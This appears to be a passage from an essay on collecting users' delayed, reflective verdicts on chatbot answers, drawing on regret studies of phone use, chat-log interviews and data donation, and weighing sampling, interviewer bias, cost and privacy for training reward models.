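Estimates of drinking based on garbage can also be too low. Ohio State University's *Sorting through recycling bins to learn about alcohol use* describes a study in which researchers collected 3,014 alcohol containers from the recycling bins of a residential center and estimated that they had held 14,103 standard drinks, slightly fewer than the residents had reported drinking. The researchers attributed the difference to residents throwing some containers in the trash or getting rid of them elsewhere. It wouldn't take many missing containers, because a standard 750-milliliter bottle of liquor holds about 17 drinks.

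So researchers have to check the record before they interpret a gap between it and a person's account. They may then learn more by asking about the gap than by correcting it. Our tenant might say in a survey that she uses the chatbot only to polish her wording, while her log is full of legal questions. A developer who trusts the log will learn how much legal advice to prepare for. If the developer also asks her, she might explain that she looks up the law elsewhere and is only double-checking, or that she relies on the chatbot completely and is embarrassed to say so. The chatbot should probably be more careful in the second case.

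### Regret over recorded phone use

Ethnographers can't follow people around all day, so some have asked participants to do the recording. In *When participants do the capturing*, Carter and Mankoff (2005) reported three diary studies in which people collected photographs, sound recordings, location data and objects. Unlike a written diary, these gave participants something to look at when they explained their day. But according to *Momento* (2007), a follow-up, participants couldn't always explain or remember what they had chosen to record.

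Automatic records may work better as reminders than records people make deliberately. *Actively Constructed Cues for Episodic Recall* cites an experiment by Sellen and others in which pictures taken automatically by a wearable camera helped people recognize and recall events better than pictures they had taken deliberately. Chatbot logs are also automatic, so they include conversations that users would not have chosen to save.

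Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to phone use in *Reflect, not Regret*. They logged which features 29 people used in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk, surveyed them for a week about regret, and then interviewed them about what had happened. Participants judged their use by what they got out of it and what else they could have done with the time.

Three patterns led to regret. People habitually checked posts from accounts they followed, and soon ran out of anything new. They searched for something and were sidetracked by the suggested posts next to the search box, or they watched "just a bit more" of a series of short videos. A log of total time on Instagram would not have shown these patterns, because messaging a friend and being sidetracked both count toward the total.

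Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed people much more of the record in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*. For a week, software on 17 participants' phones asked why they were opening an app and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. each day, participants looked through the screenshots from each session and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. On two days, they also went through the sessions with an interviewer and thought aloud about why they regretted some and valued others.

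The researchers waited until evening partly to avoid interrupting people, and partly because regret involves comparing what you did with what you could have done, which may take time. Participants most regretted sessions they had started without a specific goal. On social media, they most regretted reading comments and viewing content the algorithm had recommended. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time. They regretted these sessions only slightly more than the ones in which they did what they had intended.

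The standard in this study is a judgment made the same day with the evidence on the screen. That is closer to reflective endorsement than a thumbs-up is, but it may not have involved much reflection. The data cover 3,946 app sessions, or about 33 per person per day, and few people will think hard about every one.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people right after social media sessions and discarded answers that came more than an hour late. Across 1,445 sessions, logged session length explained only about 4% of the variation in regret, while the gap between how long people said they had intended to spend and how long they felt they had spent explained about 23%.

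That comparison favors the self-report, because participants described the gap in the same short survey as their regret. Someone who felt bad about a session may have decided afterwards that she had meant it to be shorter. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people their purpose at the start.

Ahmed and colleagues also interviewed 16 of the participants, showing each a dashboard of their own regret ratings and usage. People described losing track of time and opening social media to put off a task. A dashboard is good for finding such patterns, but it doesn't help anyone reconsider a particular session because it doesn't show what was on the screen.

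### People reading their own chats

Several studies since 2025 have used similar methods with AI. For *Relying on LLMs* (2026), 16 students brought recent chat logs to individual sessions of about 90 minutes, one for each purpose they had described. *Reactive Writers* (2026) is based partly on 19 interviews in which people watched a replay of an entire writing session they had done with AI. *CHOIR* (2025) ran a chatbot in university research labs for a month and then used each person's usage patterns as prompts in an interview with them.

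In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people chatted with an assistant while the interface flagged messages that might be manipulative. A moderator stayed silent during the chat, then went through the transcript with each participant. The moderator first asked what the participant thought the assistant had been trying to achieve, then asked about particular flags. This order is sensible, although the flags were already on the screen.

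These studies used logs to understand how people work with AI, not to train it. They differ in who chose the logs. The students picked their own, so one who had a chatbot do her whole assignment might well have brought a different log. The CHOIR interviews included only students who had used the chatbot at least once, so they left out those who had never seen a reason to try it.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to collecting the data a developer would need. They built a browser extension called BITE, which detects chatbot conversations on topics such as travel, shopping and job applications. After such a conversation, the user rates how useful, clear, harmless, relevant, accurate and trustworthy it was. When the extension later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompts the user to report whether the chatbot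 influenced the decision and whether she would now change her ratings.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 (39%) led to a second rating. First and second ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, not simply because time had passed.

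This is weak evidence about users in general. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and with six qualities tested, chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. The extension's data also can't establish whether the chatbot's advice led to the booking. People who ignored the advice, or acted on it away from the browser, would be less likely to trigger a second rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the results as exploratory. They don't treat either rating as correct, and they didn't use the ratings to train a model.

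But waiting does seem to change what people report. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), people wrote down their reactions to each answer while chatting, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Depending on the topic, 69% to 76% of the reactions were explicit approval. A developer would learn little from these approvals about what is wrong with an answer. The tenant's first reaction to her letter would also have been approval.

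Researchers can also get logs without installing anything. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then give to a research project. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories and answered a survey about how often and why they used chatbots. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used donations from 80 people.

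The exported files include a list of the answers the user has rated. A researcher could therefore show a participant an answer she once gave a thumbs-up, along with the conversation, and ask whether she still agrees with the rating. This would take little extra work in a study where people already donate their histories.

### From an interview to a training label

The following procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but none of the studies described here used the whole procedure, from a person's own chat logs to a trained model.

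The first step is to choose the chats. If users choose, they will bring the ones they remember or don't mind sharing, so a developer should draw them at random from the whole log. Guo and colleagues had a useful rule for spreading out their sample. Their app never sampled a phone session within 10 minutes of the last sampled one. After that, the chance rose steadily until it reached 100% at 120 minutes:

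chance of sampling = (minutes since the last sample − 10) / 110

With longer intervals, a similar rule would prevent half of the tenant's interview from being about one letter.

A developer may also want extra chats of a kind that often goes wrong, and can correct for this afterwards. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 chats ended with a complaint, and the developer reviews 100 of these and 100 of the others. If users stand by 40% of the answers in the first group and 80% in the second, the raw approval rate is 60%. Weighting each group by its real share gives

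0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 80% = 78%

In the interview, the user looks at the whole exchange and anything she is willing to share about what happened afterward, such as a landlord's reply. She rates the answer before explaining her rating, because people can often judge an answer without knowing why they like it.

It would help to ask two questions. The first, "Are you glad you got this answer?", covers everything that happened, including the landlord's bad temper. The second, "Given what the chatbot could have known, should it have answered differently?", is a better basis for training. The tenant might say no to the first question and yes to the second, because the chatbot could have asked about the lease. If her landlord had simply been unreasonable, she might say no to both.

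The developer could also show her a second letter generated from the same prompt and ask which she would rather have received. Her answer would be the kind of comparison used to train an ordinary reward model, but from someone who now knows the consequences of the first letter. However, nobody knows what the second letter would have led to, and she may prefer it merely because the first one failed.

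A few weeks later, she reviews some of the same chats again. An answer is labeled 1 if she approves of it both times, 0 if she rejects it both times, and 0.5 if her verdicts differ. In the yes/no formula, a label of 0.5 pulls the reward toward 0. But if she changed her mind because she had learned something, such as that a court had ruled against her landlord, the later verdict should replace the earlier one. The interviewer therefore needs to ask what has happened between the two reviews.

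Her reasons can become written criteria, such as "Ask what the lease says before drafting a letter about a deposit," which an AI system can apply to conversations that the user never reviewed. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses each person's past conversations, satisfaction scores and reasons for dissatisfaction. A language model compares answers with neighboring scores to work out what separates, say, a 3 from a 4 for that person, then predicts the person's scores for new answers without further training. The researchers checked the predictions against human satisfaction ratings, not against verdicts that people gave after seeing the consequences of the answers.

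In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reflection into the process, though they didn't use chat logs. Thirty people judged either whether a simulated character was picking apples respectfully or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. After a participant had commented on several examples, a language model listed features that seemed to matter to them and others they might consider. The participant responded, then explained their views on the examples for which the system's predictions were least certain. The system used the whole dialogue to evaluate new cases.

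Each participant also labeled 50 scenarios, and the system predicted these labels 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. Reflection may not be the reason, since the dialogue also gave the model more text about each person. And because participants labeled the scenarios afterward, the dialogue may have changed their standards to match what they had just told the system.

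### Rationalization and the interviewer's influence

People who see a record of their own behavior may feel they have to explain it, and they will invent some of their explanations. The tenant might defend the letter because she doesn't want to seem gullible, or blame the chatbot for leaving out a question she would have ignored.

A developer can test a user's stated reason against her other chats. If she says the chatbot should have asked about her lease, her log probably contains other chats in which it asked for a document before drafting something. If she rates those no higher than the rest, her reason is a poor description of what she wants. The developer could still use her ratings and drop the reason.

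The interviewer's influence is harder to remove. Asking "Did this advice turn out badly?" invites a complaint, and showing the landlord's angry reply just before asking for a verdict does much the same. An AI interviewer would question everyone more uniformly, but uniform questions can still bias everyone's answers in the same direction. Suggesting features that a user might care about, as the system built by Blair and colleagues did, can help her notice something important, but it can also give her a preference she didn't have before.

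Researchers could measure the size of these effects by assigning participants at random. Half could see the chat and what followed it, while the other half see only the chat. Another group could skip the first interview and give their verdicts only at the later date. If this group were much less critical than people who had already been interviewed, the first interview would probably have created some of the criticism.

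### Sample size, cost and privacy

The phone studies had between 17 and 29 participants, and BITE had eight. Collecting many records from each person makes up for this only partly, because one person's verdicts tend to be alike. Ahmed and colleagues found that stable differences between people accounted for about 20% of the variation in regret. When everyone reviews the same number of chats, a standard approximation for estimating an average is

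effective sample = total chats / (1 + (chats per person − 1) × 0.2)

If verdicts on chats are as correlated within each person as regret over phone use is, 2,000 chats from 200 people give about as much information as 714 independent ones. The same number from 500 people, at four each, gives as much as 1,250. Short interviews with many people would therefore be better, although ethnographers usually hold long interviews with few.

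Cost also limits this method. Suppose each of 200 people reviews ten chats twice, taking an hour each time, and earns $30 an hour, the rate in *Reactive Writers*. Their pay comes to $12,000, or $6 per chat, not counting interviewers' pay. That is 12 times the 50 cents per rating in Ghafouri and colleagues' example annotation job. No developer will collect a million labels this way. A few thousand could still be used to check a reward model trained on cheaper data, or to work out what copying and return visits mean, as the "See less often" button helped Twitter interpret other behavior.

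Privacy is a more serious obstacle for chat logs than for photographs of meals. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines the health information at risk in 202,590 ChatGPT conversations that 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated. The researchers replaced names and places with generic labels, but a conversation about someone's symptoms is still sensitive without her name. The tenant's log also contains letters from her landlord, who hasn't agreed to share them.

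Some privacy protections make it harder to interview people about their own logs. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between participants and the histories they had donated. This protects participants if the data leak, but they couldn't have their data deleted later, and a researcher couldn't go back to ask them for a second judgment. BITE is better suited to follow-up questions because it keeps browsing data on the user's own computer and, after a related event, asks whether she wants to share the records from that period.

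Letting people withhold data creates selection bias, since they may hold back the conversations that went worst. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a donation system called CANDOR that makes this bias easier to detect. Donors choose which types of data and which periods to share, and the system stores those choices with the files. Researchers can then tell whether a month is missing because the donor didn't use the service or because she withheld the data, though they still won't know what the withheld data contained.

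### Predicting the next verdict

Ethnographers judge an interpretation by how well it makes sense of what people do and say, and seldom test whether it predicts anything. A developer has to test this because a reward model will score answers that no interviewee has seen.

Ahmed and colleagues did test prediction, though for phone use. A model using only phone data from before the sessions ranked a session that a person regretted more than her own median above one that she didn't about 73% of the time. Adding smartwatch data raised this to 74%. They split each person's sessions at random between training and testing, so the model could learn from Friday's sessions to predict Wednesday's. It would probably do somewhat worse at predicting future sessions.

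For chatbots, a fair test would train one reward model on ratings that users gave at the time and another on the verdicts they gave about the same chats in interviews. Both models would then predict interview verdicts on new chats from people whose data trained neither model. The developer shouldn't expect either model to come near 100% accuracy. If people repeat their verdict 72% of the time and every chat is equally uncertain, even the best possible predictor would match the next verdict only about 83% of the time.

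The developer should also compare the two models at equal cost by training the first on 12 times as many ratings. If the first model then predicts people's reviewed verdicts as well as the second does, the interviews aren't worth their cost as training data.
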